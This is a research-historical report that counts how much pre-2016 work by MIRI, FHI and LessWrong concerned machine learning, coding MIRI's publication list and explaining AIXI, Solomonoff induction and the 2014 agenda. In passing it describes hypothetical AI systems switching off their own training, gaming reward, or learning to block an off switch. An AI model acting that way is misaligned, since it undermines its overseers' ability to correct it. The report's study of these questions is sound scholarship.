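# How much of the work of MIRI, FHI and LessWrong before 2016 was about machine learning

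## The claim, the three bodies, and a rule for counting

Much of the early writing on whether advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity came from three sources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, co-founded in 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford University, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom from 2005 to 2024. LessWrong is a community blog on rationality that opened in 2009 with Yudkowsky's essays as its first posts. All three were active well before AI risk became a respectable subject, and people still argue about how good their early work was.

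Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program improves at a task from data or feedback, without anyone writing the solution by hand. It produced the chatbots and image generators of the 2020s. Critics have long complained that the people who worried earliest about AI ignored machine learning until about 2016. Defenders respond by naming people who didn't. Both sides argue mostly by example, even though the papers and posts are largely public and anyone with some patience can count them.

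### What the critics say

Clara Collier, who calls herself a rationalist and shares the worry about superintelligent AI, made a recent version of the charge in the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025. Her article, *More Was Possible*, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published that year by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Collier writes that the core of MIRI's story was in place by 2008: an AI improves its own design in a runaway process, becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and kills everyone in pursuit of some alien goal. She says Yudkowsky worked this out with hand-coded systems in mind, saw little potential in deep learning, and for years was "highly skeptical of neural networks". In her view, the technology then turned out to be completely different, but the conclusions did not change. She adds that mainstream AI researchers also underrated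 deep learning and that Yudkowsky has since admitted his mistake.

The part about hand-coding is a little too simple. In his 2008 blog post *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that neural networks would cure the failures of older, logic-based AI, but he also said that those logic-based systems would never reach general intelligence. Doubting neural networks also didn't mean ignoring machine learning, since much of the machine learning of 2008 didn't use them.

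Collier's charge is about what one man believed. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a blog post of 2018, has a wider one, about what two institutions produced. Its author thinks that two wildly different fields go by the name of AI. One is machine learning. The other is "philosophical, abstract reasoning" about intelligence and existential risk, propped up by "hand-wavey mathematical notions", and for this the post points the reader to FHI and MIRI. It then lists five pieces of work that had begun to bring the two fields together. The oldest is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from 2016, which fits the date that critics usually give for the change. (Two of the five had FHI researchers among their authors, so by 2018 the description of FHI was already out of date on the post's own evidence.)

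Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made the point about people instead of papers, saying that those who shared Elon Musk's fears were "philosophers, social scientists, writers", not the researchers working on AI. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* takes his remark from a *New York Times* report.

MIRI also has critics inside the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people who all took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and many of them criticised MIRI, for various reasons. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the criticism went unanswered. The interviews are decent evidence of MIRI's reputation, but they are no evidence of what it published.

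The claims about beliefs, output and training are separate, and one can be true while another is false. For example, someone could have expected neural networks to succeed and still have spent the decade on decision theory. A count of publications can test the claim about output, and surveys can provide some evidence about training. What Yudkowsky believed in 2008 is a biographical question that this report doesn't try to answer.

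### What the defenders answer

The most common defence is to list exceptions. Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, gives a friendly version of it in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). In 2015 he went to an effective altruism conference, was taken aback by how much of the talk was about AI, and wrote a sceptical article about it for Vox. He now says he was plainly wrong. At the conference he met Chris Olah, then "doing AI stuff at Google", who later more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Matthews also met Amanda Askell, who was working on a philosophy PhD, and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal, and he notes that neither had yet moved to AI safety full-time.

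As a defence against the charge about machine learning this is thinner than it first looks. Only one of the three was working in the field at the time, and he was at Google, not at MIRI or FHI. Matthews isn't really trying to answer Collier, either. His point is that these people were right to take AI seriously, which they could have been without reading a single machine learning paper. (He also works for a funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, that has given MIRI several million dollars.)

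Memoirs contain other possible exceptions. *Diary of a Doomer*, a LessWrong post, describes its writer going in one afternoon from not knowing what discipline to pursue to knowing that it had to be a deep learning research group. A handful of such cases is enough to refute the claim that *nobody* cared about machine learning, but doesn't affect the claim that few people did. It also doesn't show whether these people influenced what MIRI, FHI or LessWrong worked on.

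MIRI's defenders also reply that the work never depended on how anyone would build an AI. The researchers asked what one would want from a very capable system and tried to state precisely what would stand in the way of getting it. On this view, the answers would hold for neural networks or for anything else. Whether or not this was a good research strategy, defenders who give this reply concede the count. They are explaining why there might be few papers on machine learning, which they think was fine.

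Another reply is that almost everyone missed deep learning. Matthews says that even most computer scientists did not anticipate its rapid success, and Collier grants much the same. This is a good answer to a charge about deep learning, but it doesn't excuse ignoring machine learning altogether, which spam filters, speech recognisers and film recommendations already used in 2008. Many capable people ignored neural networks, but machine learning as a whole was harder to ignore. How much harder depends on how large a part of AI it was at the time, for which there are figures below.

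### MIRI, FHI and LessWrong

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, dates MIRI's founding to 27 July 2000, when Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins set it up as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". At first it published design documents for such a machine, and it started and then cancelled a programming language, Flare, to help build it. Outreach grew later, with a public conference, the Singularity Summit, every year from 2006 to 2012. Under Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, the institute gave up the conference, cut back its outreach and turned to mathematical research. It also took its present name, announcing it in January 2013, though the chronology dates the change to 2012 and Collier dates it to 2014. A single percentage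 for 2000 to 2015 is therefore an average over years in which the institute changed its purpose at least twice.

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, within Oxford's philosophy faculty. Its researchers wrote about AI, but also about other threats to human survival, the ethics of improving human abilities, copying a brain into a computer, and how to reason from the fact that one exists. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the institute, and the idea of AI risk, to a large public. FHI's researchers had academic careers to look after, so they needed to publish in journals and with university presses, whose referees and editors had their own views on what belonged in a philosophy journal.

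LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. The Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong* describes LessWrong as a community resource for refining "the art of human rationality". It explains that Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he decided to teach the thinking skills he believed the research needed, hoping to find and train other researchers. Anyone could sign up and post. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day, and reached its low in 2016 and 2017, after many of the best-known writers had left for their own blogs or other projects. Because the site was busiest just before and just as deep learning took off, any count of all its posts is weighted towards the years when there was less deep learning to write about.

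The same people were involved in all three bodies. Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, started LessWrong, and wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Bostrom sat on MIRI's advisory board. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, was also a research associate of MIRI and posted often on LessWrong. One idea could appear as a post, a technical report and a journal article. A joint paper belongs on the lists of both institutes, so the three results should not be added together or treated as independent evidence.

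The three bodies also produced different kinds of output. MIRI released many of its papers itself, without having to satisfy referees or fit a discipline, so its list is a fairly direct record of what it chose to work on. FHI's list reflects both what its researchers chose and what journals would accept. A LessWrong post might have taken a month or a couple of hours to write, so ten per cent of posts does not represent the same amount of attention as ten per cent of papers.

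### The technical ideas, as far as a count needs them

A spam filter built with machine learning starts with a set of adjustable numbers, say one for every word in the dictionary. Engineers feed it thousands of messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam. For each message, the program makes a guess, compares it with the mark, and shifts its numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It learns to identify spam without anyone writing down what spam looks like. In reinforcement learning, which suits games and robots, the feedback is a reward, such as points, instead of a correct answer, and the program has to learn by trial and error which actions earn it.

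A neural network is one kind of program that can learn this way. Its adjustable numbers are the strengths of the connections between simple units, which sit in layers, each passing its results to the next. Deep learning means machine learning with many such layers. Its rise is usually dated to 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep network. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. That May, *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) surveyed results in language, vision, speech and reinforcement learning. It treated deep learning as the established approach and considered which new approach might "revolutionize modern deep learning".

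So someone could fairly blame a research group for missing deep learning only from roughly 2012 to 2015, but for missing machine learning in general at any point in the period.

Some of what MIRI and its circle discussed was about learning, but about a kind of learner that nobody could build. The standard example is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s as an ideal method of prediction. Suppose that you have seen a string of zeros and ones, x, and want to know what comes next. Consider every computer program that would print a string beginning with x, and give each program p a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The total weight of x is

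M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next symbol is 1 is, up to a technical correction, M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 on the end. (A careful definition adds a condition on which programs enter the sum, so that it stays finite.) Short programs dominate: one of 20 bits counts for 1,024 times as much as one of 30 bits. After 0101010101, nearly all the weight is on programs that simply carry on alternating, so the method predicts a 0. It is a precise form of the old advice to prefer simple explanations. No computer can carry it out in full, because there is no general way to find out which programs will ever print the string and which will run for ever without doing so.

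AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, adds actions to this. At each step it considers every possible course of action, uses the Solomonoff weights to predict the observations and rewards that would follow, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is a reinforcement learner, but it requires unlimited computing power, so it too is mathematics rather than software.

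An engineer who works on image classifiers would say this isn't machine learning, but there is a respectable case that it is. AIXI is a theory of how an ideal learner would behave, and Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, later co-founded DeepMind. Since reasonable people will disagree, it makes sense to count both with and without this work.

Two other subjects that come up constantly in MIRI's work, decision theory and logical uncertainty, do not involve learning from data. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. MIRI was interested in cases that textbooks mostly leave out, such as an agent playing a game against an exact copy of itself, where it can infer the copy's choice from its own. Logical uncertainty is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted.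 For example, one in ten seems a sensible probability that the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is a 7, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so the probability can only be zero or one.

### The rule

Each work goes into exactly one of the rule's four levels, according to its main subject. The examples in the table are invented.

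| Level | The work is mainly about | Invented example | In the narrow count? | In the broad count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | a learning method of the kind practitioners used, which the authors apply, test or analyse | A paper trains a reinforcement learner in a simulated room with an off switch and measures how often it learns to block the switch | Yes | Yes |
| Broad only | an idealised learner, such as AIXI or an agent that learns what to value | A paper proves that an AIXI-like agent, unsure of its own goals, would pay to find out more about them | No | Yes |
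| Mention | something else, with machine learning as an example or as evidence for a forecast | An essay on arms races points to progress in image recognition as a reason to expect powerful AI by 2050 | No | No |
| None | something else, with no machine learning in it worth speaking of | A paper asks how an agent should choose when a perfect predictor has read its source code | No | No |

The main subject is the one stated in the title and abstract (or a post's title and opening paragraphs), checked against the body where these are vague. Searching for the word "learning" instead would include many posts about how people learn and miss some papers on classifiers.

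A work that simplifies AIXI enough to run on a computer and then tests it on games counts as narrow, because the result is a real learning program. A beginner's guide to a commonly used method also counts as narrow, even if it contains nothing new. A paper on logical uncertainty counts as "none" unless its main subject is a learner. Where two levels seem to fit equally well, the work goes into the higher one. This rule deliberately favours the defence, so if the share still comes out low, the critics' case doesn't depend on strict coding.

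This report marks a figure "own count" if it comes from applying the rule to a list rather than from someone else's published figures. Each own count comes with the list, the years and the denominator so that readers can repeat it.

### Shares of what?

The answer can depend on the denominator. Suppose an institute has published 100 works. Forty are about AI, ten of those are technical, and four of the ten are about machine learning in the narrow sense. A critic can correctly say that machine learning made up 4 per cent of the institute's output, and a defender can correctly say that it made up 40 per cent of its technical AI work.

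The choice of denominator matters even more for LessWrong. Dividing by all posts makes the machine learning share tiny, because it counts posts on subjects like overcoming procrastination, which are no evidence that their authors neglected machine learning. Dividing only by posts on technical AI could make the share look large even if very few posts discussed machine learning. The critics complain that people wrote about AI and left out how it was actually being built, so works about AI are the natural denominator. The share of all works is also useful, because it shows how much attention AI got in the first place.

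The choice of years has a similar effect. A list that starts in 2000 includes a decade when only a minority of specialists favored deep learning, while a list that starts in 2012 has so few papers that two or three can change the result considerably.

When a defender cites a paper to show that MIRI or FHI took machine learning seriously, the question here is whether the paper is *representative*, meaning typical of what the institute put out. Whether it was influential is a separate question. One article can matter more to the history of a field than the fifty others on the same list, but it is still one of fifty-one. Because a count gives every work the same weight, it can establish what was typical but is almost no use for judging what was important.

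### How much of AI was machine learning?

Whether a share of 10 per cent is low depends on how much other AI research was about machine learning. The 2018 AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, provides a partial comparison. It sorts the AI papers in Scopus, a large database of academic literature, by subfield. "Machine learning and probabilistic reasoning" accounted for 28 per cent of the papers from 2010 and 56 per cent of those from 2017.

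A straight line between those two points gives 48 per cent for 2015. The real figure was probably lower, because the growth came late. Papers on neural networks increased by about 3 per cent a year from 2010 to 2014, and by about 37 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. For 2010 to 2015, these numbers support only a rough estimate of three to five papers in ten.

The category doesn't match the narrow count. It includes probabilistic reasoning, some of which involves no learning, and this raises the figure. Neural networks have a separate category that overlaps with this one, so some machine learning papers may be left out, which would lower the figure. Still, more than a quarter of AI papers already fell into this category around 2010, before deep learning had had much success, which rules out the excuse that machine learning was then a minor part of AI.

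This standard is fair for MIRI's technical papers after 2013, which were meant as contributions to AI research. It is harsh for FHI, since nobody expects a centre of philosophers to publish like a computer science department. It hardly applies to LessWrong posts, which didn't have to be about AI.

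## MIRI's publication list, 2001 to 2015

MIRI's work is the easiest of the three to count, because MIRI keeps a public list of its publications. It lists 84 articles under the years 2001 to 2015, and copies of the list from June and July 2026 both show that number. One of the 84 is about machine learning on the narrow count, and nine are on the broad count.

| Years | Articles | Narrow count | Broad count |
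|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2009 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2010 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2012 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 2013 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| 2015 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 84 | 1 (1.2%) | 9 (10.7%) |

(Own count. Each article goes under the year where MIRI files it, and the denominator is all articles. The count leaves out the four books that MIRI lists for the same years, none of which is mainly about machine learning.)

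The nine are a paper by Peter de Blanc from 2009, one by Daniel Dewey from 2011, two by Bill Hibbard from 2012, a short note by Benja Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon from 2014, and four works from 2015: one by Kaj Sotala, two by Nate Soares, and one by Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor. The other 75 are in neither count. Some of them mention machine learning, but an exact count of those would require reading all 75 in full and wouldn't change either total.

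### The one narrow paper and the closest runner-up

Sotala's *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI* (2015) is the only work in the narrow count, and it barely qualifies. An AI may have to act on fuzzy concepts, such as well-being or rights, that nobody can define formally. According to the abstract MIRI published when the paper came out, Sotala reviews evidence that the human brain forms its concepts with a fairly small set of rules, and suggests that an AI using similar rules might learn concepts similar to ours. Engineers weren't using the brain's method, but a learner that copies the brain isn't an idealised one like AIXI either, since brains exist and run on limited power. Neither level fits well, so the tie-break puts the paper in the higher one. A strict reader would move it down, which would reduce the narrow count for the whole period to zero.

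*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) is the hardest publication to classify, since its central idea comes from ordinary machine learning. Soares points out that nobody can write down by hand what a cat looks like on video, but that engineers can train a program to recognise cats from labelled examples. He asks whether a superintelligent AI could learn what people value in the same way, from outcomes labelled good or bad.

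Soares then describes what could go wrong. A system that can modify itself might switch off its own training, because more training would change its ratings and lead it away from outcomes it currently rates highly. A system that has learned to make diamond, defined by the carbon atoms in its model of physics, might lose track of its goal when it moves to a better model that has protons and neutrons in place of atoms. A system might also learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Soares retells an old parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden in woods and did very well until someone showed it new photographs. The original pictures with tanks had all been taken on a cloudy day and those without tanks on a sunny one, so the program had learned to tell dull pictures from bright ones.

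Anyone who trains classifiers would recognise at least the last of these problems. Soares also discusses inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000 and in which a program infers another agent's reward from its behaviour. But he doesn't train or test anything, and his learner is an imagined superintelligence that learns what to value, which almost exactly matches the rule's description of the broad level. The report therefore counts as broad only, though a reader could reasonably disagree.

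Yudkowsky had already told the tank story, with a neural network making the mistake, in a MIRI publication, his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The chapter is about why AI might be dangerous and why people reason badly about it. It uses the neural network as a warning, so it counts as a mention of machine learning.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) also counts as a mention, because machine learning isn't its main subject. Grace measured how fast algorithms had improved in six areas, including machine learning, chess programs and the factoring of large numbers, to learn how quickly software gets better, which matters for forecasting AI. Machine learning makes up a sixth of the report, a larger share than in most works on the list.

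Most mentions are much less substantial. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2013) brings up reinforcement learning in a footnote only to exclude it from the discussion of an advanced AI's goals: "we do not have in mind today's reinforcement learning agents".

### Learners that nobody could build

The remaining works in the broad count are mathematics about ideal or imagined learners, and the oldest is a theorem about agents like AIXI. Such an agent rates a plan by its expected utility. For each environment it might be in, it multiplies the probability of that environment by how good the result would be there, then adds up the products. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) asked what happens if the agent gives every computable environment some probability and there is no limit to how good a result can be.

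Solomonoff's weights give an environment whose program is 30 bits long a weight of about one in a billion. But a short program can produce an enormous number, so the payoff in that environment could be far more than a billion, which makes the weight times the payoff greater than one. De Blanc proves that this happens for infinitely many environments. The sum that gives the agent's expected utility therefore has no finite value, and the agent has no way to choose between plans. He thinks the simplest remedy may be to put a ceiling on utility. The paper goes in the broad count because it is about a learner with a Solomonoff-like prior, although it would not help anyone build a practical system such as a spam filter.

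His second paper belongs in the other category. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is about what an agent should do when its goal refers to things that its new model of the world doesn't contain, a problem Soares later illustrated with diamond. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, then learns that there are five. He looks for a translation between the two models under which each predicts the other's behaviour as closely as possible. To find it, he uses a hill-climbing program, which starts from random numbers and keeps making changes that improve the fit. The best translation from ten runs sent the old goal to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope.

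De Blanc ran a program, which few people on this list did. But the program fits one hand-written model to another, and the paper doesn't cover how the agent learned that the corridor was longer. He brings up reinforcement learning only to call it "unsatisfactory", because a reward signal is a stand-in for the changes the builders want. I therefore count the paper as another that only mentions machine learning.

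Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) is easier to classify, because its subject is in its title. According to Hibbard's summary in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner will change its surroundings to get reward without doing what its designers intended, and he considered agents with other kinds of utility function. Hibbard then proposes his own design.

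Hibbard's design has two stages. An agent first watches people without acting on the world, and builds a model of their surroundings and their values. A different agent then uses the model to decide what to do. The watching agent picks the program q that makes the following as large as possible:

P(h given q) × 4^(−length of q in bits),

where h is everything that it has observed. The left-hand factor rewards programs that explain the observations and the right-hand one penalises long programs. Unlike AIXI's calculations, this one is certain to finish. A program that simply stores all the observations in a table has some length n, and no program longer than n can score better than the table, so the agent only has to try the programs of up to n bits. But if n is a million, there are more than 2 to the power of a million programs to try. Hibbard proves that the search ends and doesn't run it.

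He was also interested in practice. He noted that translation programs had become more accurate once they learned from large samples of real text instead of following rules written by linguists, and he hoped that statistics could capture human values in the same way. But the learner he analyses is an ideal one. His companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), applies similar mathematics to a tool for simulating AI designs and looking for dangers in them. The paper is as much about the tool as the learner, so the tie-break puts it in the broad count.

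Two papers from 2015 use the same idea but are coded differently. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that a computer could run. No computer could run AIXI itself, so it cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gets around this kind of problem with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. The device avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. The paper uses it to give game theory a foundation in which the players are an ordinary part of the world, and is coded "none". *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses the same device to build versions of the two idealised learners in its title, and is included in the broad count.

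Of the two remaining works, Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) is about what Solomonoff induction and AIXI would have to look like if the learner were part of the world it was learning about. The other, Fallenstein and Stiennon's note *"Loudness"* (2014), is about an agent that isn't sure which utility function is right. As Soares observed, this problem is a lot like adding up votes, and the agent in the note does little learning. But an agent that is to learn what to value has to start from some such uncertainty, so the note can be counted as work on machine learning, though it is a borderline case.

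### A paper under the wrong label

The labels on arXiv are a poor shortcut for counting MIRI's machine learning papers. arXiv is a site where researchers post papers before, or instead of, publishing them in a journal, and it sorts computer science papers into categories. MIRI's list shows the category for only six of the 84 articles. Only one of the six has the machine learning label, though it is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

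*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) starts from a sequence of numbers that grows very quickly. The first is 27, or 3 to the power of 3. The second is 3 to the power of 27, which is about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each one the exponent of the one below it. Probably nobody will ever know whether that third number begins with a 1. But many sequences follow Benford's law, which states that the share of numbers beginning with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1, this is about 30.1 per cent, which would be a sensible guess at the probability. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would arrive at such a figure without a programmer supplying it.

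To judge a statement, their algorithm uses short programs to pick out groups of statements to which it belongs. Within a group, it takes the earlier statements that it has had time to prove or disprove, and works out the fraction F that are true. Any probability P that it might assign then gets a penalty for disagreeing with that fraction:

|F − P| × √Q / (K × √(log log Q)),

where Q is the number of settled statements in the group and K is the length in bits of a program that helped to pick the group. Disagreement with a large group therefore costs more, and disagreement with a group that only a long and contrived program can find costs less. Roughly speaking, the algorithm chooses the probability for which the worst penalty is smallest. (In the full version two programs pick each group, and the algorithm also takes the length of the other one into account.) The main theorem is that when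 the truth of the statements in a sequence looks like the tosses of a biased coin, the algorithm's probabilities approach the coin's true bias.

The algorithm resembles learning in that it goes from settled cases to unsettled ones, and it appears under the heading "A Learning Algorithm". But its only examples are statements it has proved or disproved, and it has no data about anything outside mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues also distinguish their problem, which they say is about "uncertainty about logic", from statistical relational learning, a part of machine learning that builds probabilistic models with logical structure. The paper counts as "none" because the rule gives that label to papers on logical uncertainty unless their main subject is a learner, and this abstract presents a way of assigning probabilities to sentences and never mentions data or training.

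Counting by label would have included the wrong paper, although the total would still have matched the narrow figure of one paper out of 84.

### How far the numbers move

Several of these decisions could have gone the other way. A generous reader might add three works to the broad count: de Blanc's paper about the corridor, the one on Benford's law, and Jeremy Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Metamathematics* (2013), which, judging by its title, is at least partly about learning from evidence. That would raise the broad count to 12 of 84, or 14.3 per cent. If the same reader also included *The Value Learning Problem* and Grace's report in the narrow count, it would rise to 3 of 84, or 3.6 per cent. A strict reader would put the narrow count at zero.

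The share under the broad count is nine times the share under the narrow count, while the most doubtful decisions about individual papers shift either figure by only a few percentage points. Critics and defenders who quote very different numbers for MIRI are therefore probably disagreeing about whether AIXI is machine learning, rather than about what MIRI published.

Counting only the works about AI barely changes the shares, since nearly everything on the list is about AI. Four works are clearly about something else: Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on cognitive biases, a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos, and Grace's two historical studies of how scientists handled dangerous knowledge, one on Leó Szilárd and nuclear weapons and the other on the Asilomar conference. Without them, the shares are 1 of 80 and 9 of 80.

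Counting only MIRI's technical work from 2013 onwards gives a fairer comparison with the rest of AI. By the coding below, one of these 35 works is in the narrow count and five are in the broad count (own count). MIRI's narrow share is about 3 per cent and its broad share about 14 per cent, compared with the rough estimate of 30 to 50 per cent of papers for AI as a whole.

### What the other 75 works were about

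| Years | Logic, decision theory and agent design | Forecasting, strategy and risk | Ethics and human values | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2009 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2010 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2012 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 2014 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 31 | 10 | 2 |

(Own count, by main subject, for the works outside the broad count. The boundary between forecasting and ethics is loose, and a few works could go in either column. "Other" is a 2007 chapter by Yudkowsky on how a mind might be organised, and the paper on embryos.)

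Until 2012, people at MIRI mostly wrote about whether powerful AI was coming, what it might do, and what it ought to value. They wrote papers on arms control, the economics of minds that run as software, uploaded brains that merge with one another, and the poor record of people who predict AI. The best-known paper on ethics is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. This kind of work doesn't require knowing how any actual AI program operates, and some of it hardly depends on machine learning.

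The subject matter changed abruptly after 2012. Only two of the 31 articles up to then are about logic, decision theory or the design of agents, compared with 30 of the 53 from 2013 to 2015. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also dates the move from outreach to mathematical research to 2013, and MIRI later called 2013 a "focus-shifting year". The old subjects took longer to fade. In the spring of 2013 MIRI was still announcing chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection about machine superintelligence, together with a 93-page report by Yudkowsky on how fast an AI could improve itself. Nine of the 22 articles for 2013 are about forecasting, strategy or risk, as are two of the 14 for 2015.

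Much of the new mathematics came from one problem, which MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. It concerns an AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Before building a better version of itself that also acts only on proofs, the AI would have to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. But by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then it can already prove the statement itself. So a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, and the AI cannot prove this about a successor that reasons as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The notes and reports that followed proposed ways around it, showed that some way around it failed, or explained the background.

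Other papers of these years used similar logic to study programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. If the programs can read each other's source code, each can cooperate because it has proved that the other will too. MIRI also released a little software. Soares and Fallenstein's *Botworld*, a file of working Haskell code, simulates a grid of robots that can take each other apart. It is meant for posing problems about self-modifying agents, not for studying learning.

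This work was much more technical than what came before, but it was no closer to machine learning. The broad count includes 4 of the 31 articles up to 2012 and 5 of the 53 afterwards. Neither count includes any of the 22 articles from 2013. The image recognition contest of 2012 had made deep learning famous only months earlier. MIRI had just decided to become a research institute in earnest, and it put its effort into logic.

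The list moved somewhat in the other direction in 2015, when four of the 14 articles were in the broad count, as many as in all of 2001 to 2012. The numbers are so small that a coder who left out two of those four would halve the figure, but it fits the usual account that things began to change around 2016, though perhaps a year early.

### Where the list is weak evidence

MIRI has gone on editing the list and the works on it. MIRI's *Revisions*, a page that describes itself as incomplete, gives later versions of several works from the period. The Benford paper acquired another author after its first version. MIRI's research agenda of 2014 has a title on today's list that it only received in July 2016. *The Value Learning Problem* went through an edit in March 2016, so anybody who codes the current version is partly coding work from after the period. (The descriptions above of that report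 and of the Benford paper follow the first versions.)

MIRI lists an article under the year it first appeared, but the citation next to it often has the year of its latest publication. *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI announced on 29 January 2015 (*New report*, 2015), is listed under 2015 with a citation dated 2018. Four of the 84 have citations dated 2016 or later. A program that read only the citations would drop all four and give a broad count of 8 out of 80.

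Even the year headings are not a perfect guide to what came before 2016. MIRI announced *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* alongside news from 2015 but lists it under 2016, when it appeared at a workshop. The paper is about why agents with different goals would seek similar resources, so including it would add one to the denominator and nothing to either count.

It is also unclear whether all of this work counts as MIRI's. Sotala was a research associate, not a member of staff, when his paper came out. De Blanc gave Temple University as his address in 2009, and Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, according to MIRI's *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Without Hibbard's two papers, the broad count falls to 7 of 82. Ten further articles have Bostrom, Armstrong or Anders Sandberg, all of FHI, among their authors (own count). None of the ten is in the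 broad count. They are about strategy and ethics, except for *Corrigibility* (2015), which is about how to make an AI accept being switched off and is also listed on FHI's website.

The count ignores length, so Yudkowsky's 93-page report has the same weight as a two-page note. MIRI released seven brief reports from one workshop in December 2013, all about logic and related puzzles. Combining the seven into one would reduce the total to 78 and raise the broad share slightly, to 11.5 per cent. Weighting by pages would change the broad share much more, and would lower it. The nine works in the broad count total roughly 70 pages (own count), so Yudkowsky's report alone is longer than all nine combined.

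None of these problems could hide a large amount of work on machine learning, but the list also leaves out blog posts, which could contain a lot of it. It omits the posts on a forum that MIRI opened in 2015 for technical discussion of its research problems. It also omits 16 ideas that Armstrong wrote up one by one after MIRI paid for him to go on a solitary retreat that year and think about how to control an AI. Sotala followed his paper on concepts with posts on LessWrong, and the first, *Concept Safety* (2015), now has the site's machine learning tag. Researchers often try out new interests in informal writing before they put them into papers, so a count of papers may miss the beginning of a change.

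## MIRI's research agendas, reading guides and course lists

MIRI's publication list shows what its researchers finished, while its research agendas and advice to students show what it wanted other people to work on and know. The difference is modest, even though a small institute may want far more work on a subject than its staff can do. Learning had a larger place in the 2014 agenda than in the papers, though this was mostly learning by imagined superintelligences. But in the same year, two years after deep learning became famous, MIRI removed machine learning from the list of subjects it recommended to students.

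### Six topics and fifteen problems

MIRI announced the agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, giving it good goals, and making sure it lets its programmers correct their mistakes. The paper divides these into six topics, with 15 labelled open problems.

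| Topic | What it asks | Open problems | About learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? | 2 | 1 |
| Decision theory | How can an agent work out what would happen if it did something that it won't do? | 2 | 0 |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical statement that nobody has had time to prove or refute? | 2 | 0 |
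| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor that is smarter than itself? | 2 | 0 |
| Error tolerance | What would make an agent accept correction, or being switched off? | 3 | 0 |
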